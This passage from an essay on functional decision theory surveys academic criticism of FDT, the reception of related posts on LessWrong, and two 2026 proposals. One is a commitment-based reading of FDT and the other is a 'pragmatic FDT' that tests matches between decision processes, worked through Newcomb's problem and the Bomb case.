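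Unfamiliar terms also seem to put people off. The philosopher Hilary Greaves said in an interview that AI researchers "have been throwing around terms" such as "functional decision theory", and that it is unclear whether these terms refer to a genuine competitor to CDT and EDT. She thinks the literature on these theories is less precise than the academic literature. Shlegeris, who finds the published criticisms of FDT unpersuasive, guessed that Schwarz's complaints about neglected literature were "completely legitimate". Better writing would have removed some of these obstacles, but Greaves's complaint is partly about the theory itself, which nobody has yet stated precisely.

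Social pressure may also affect opinion on LessWrong. In the list of later posts attached to *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the 2026 attack by Bentham's Bulldog had a score of −13 on LessWrong and 7 on the Effective Altruism Forum. A 2023 essay called *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong* had −17 on LessWrong and 46 on the Forum. Both posts are combative, and readers may have been reacting to the tone, so the scores are weak evidence that LessWrong readers punish dissent about decision theory. One LessWrong reader wondered whether some supporters of FDT are being strategic, spending their lives praising one-boxing in case predictors are watching, and planning to take both boxes when it first really matters.

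### Giving up the word "rational"

In July 2026, two writers tried to bring the sides closer together. The one who wrote the pragmatic version of FDT posted first. Five days later, the other proposed treating LessWrong's decision theory as a theory of commitment and leaving it to academics to say which acts are rational.

The commitment theorist's "great commitment" is to always act in the way it would have been good to commit to beforehand. Making this commitment is supposed to be good by definition and to make anyone who does so an FDT agent for practical purposes. The author compares it to telling oneself in the evening to get up early, which can work even if one doesn't feel like it in the morning.

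A causal decision theorist would not accept the whole commitment, because it also covers predictions and copies that already exist. The author answers that this hardly matters to people, because nobody has been predicting them accurately enough. That may be true, but philosophers and FDT's defenders disagree about cases where someone has already predicted the agent accurately.

The proposal also leaves FDT's central notion undefined. An agent who asks what it would have been good to commit to still has to know what would have followed from that commitment, which the author treats as a separate problem. The author suspects that the method works well with EDT, but the combination would be close to the evidential version of Meacham's theory and would share EDT's difficulty with the smoking lesion.

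To accept this settlement, defenders of FDT would have to stop saying that two-boxing is irrational and that taking Left in Bomb is rational. Critics would give up less, since Parfit and MacAskill already accept that it can be rational to make oneself into someone who later acts irrationally. Critics would need to agree that it is worth working out which commitments to make, and that someone who burns to death out of loyalty to her past self isn't simply confused. But they would still tell her to break the commitment if she can.

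### Links that one can test

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* deals with the problem that the commitment theorist leaves aside, without trying to say what makes two algorithms the same or what would be true in an impossible world. An agent following pragmatic FDT starts with the act that CDT recommends and its expected utility. She then looks for a process elsewhere whose inputs and outputs she can match with her own, and estimates the probability that the match is real. If she would do better by acting as though her choice also set that process's output, she does so. Otherwise she follows CDT.

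An agent following functional decision theory looks for matches between her decision process and other processes by ordinary means. She can compare source code, feed both processes the same inputs and try to make them diverge, or test a supposed predictor in randomised trials. If a predictor simulates her, there is a match and she takes one box. If the predictor looks only at a gene, she finds no match and takes both boxes. MacAskill's worry about the US economy also loses its force, since nobody has found a usable match between a person's reasoning and the economy.

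The steps as written have a flaw, however. Suppose that she is sure a simulation matches her and that it is right 99% of the time, so one-boxing is worth $990,000. What she compares this with is the value CDT gives to taking both boxes, and that depends on how confident she already is that box B is full. If she expects to take both boxes, it is only $11,000, and she switches to one-boxing. But if she knows her own method and expects to take one box, she will be 99% confident that B is full, and two-boxing is worth

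0.99 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $991,000

Now CDT's act looks better by $1,000, and she switches back.

The author could fix this by assuming that the simulation would match the agent whichever choice she considers, so that two-boxing is always worth $11,000. But then she is comparing what would happen if her function had different outputs, and the proposal was meant to avoid that kind of supposition. The author's best answer, given in a footnote, is that impossible suppositions do harm only if the agent follows them to a contradiction, and her fixed rules stop her before then. The author admits that a predictor could defeat such rigid rules, for example by rewarding the agent for choosing her second-best option.

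Defenders who accept pragmatic FDT would have to give up hope that one recommendation is correct for everyone in a given situation, since agents who are better at finding matches will sometimes choose differently. In return, they would get a theory that an engineer could begin to build. Critics would have to concede much more than the commitment theorist asks. A two-boxer can agree that the simulation matches her and that she has tested it thoroughly, yet still maintain that whether the money is in the box is already settled.

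The author compares the agent in Bomb to a company with a policy of never paying ransoms. The policy keeps almost all extortionists away, but very occasionally one misjudges the company, and the company loses its data. The author writes in the post, "Critics judge the branch; defenders judge the policy", and doesn't think the word "rational" settles which side is right. A critic can accept the comparison and still ask why the company shouldn't pay just this once if nobody will ever find out.
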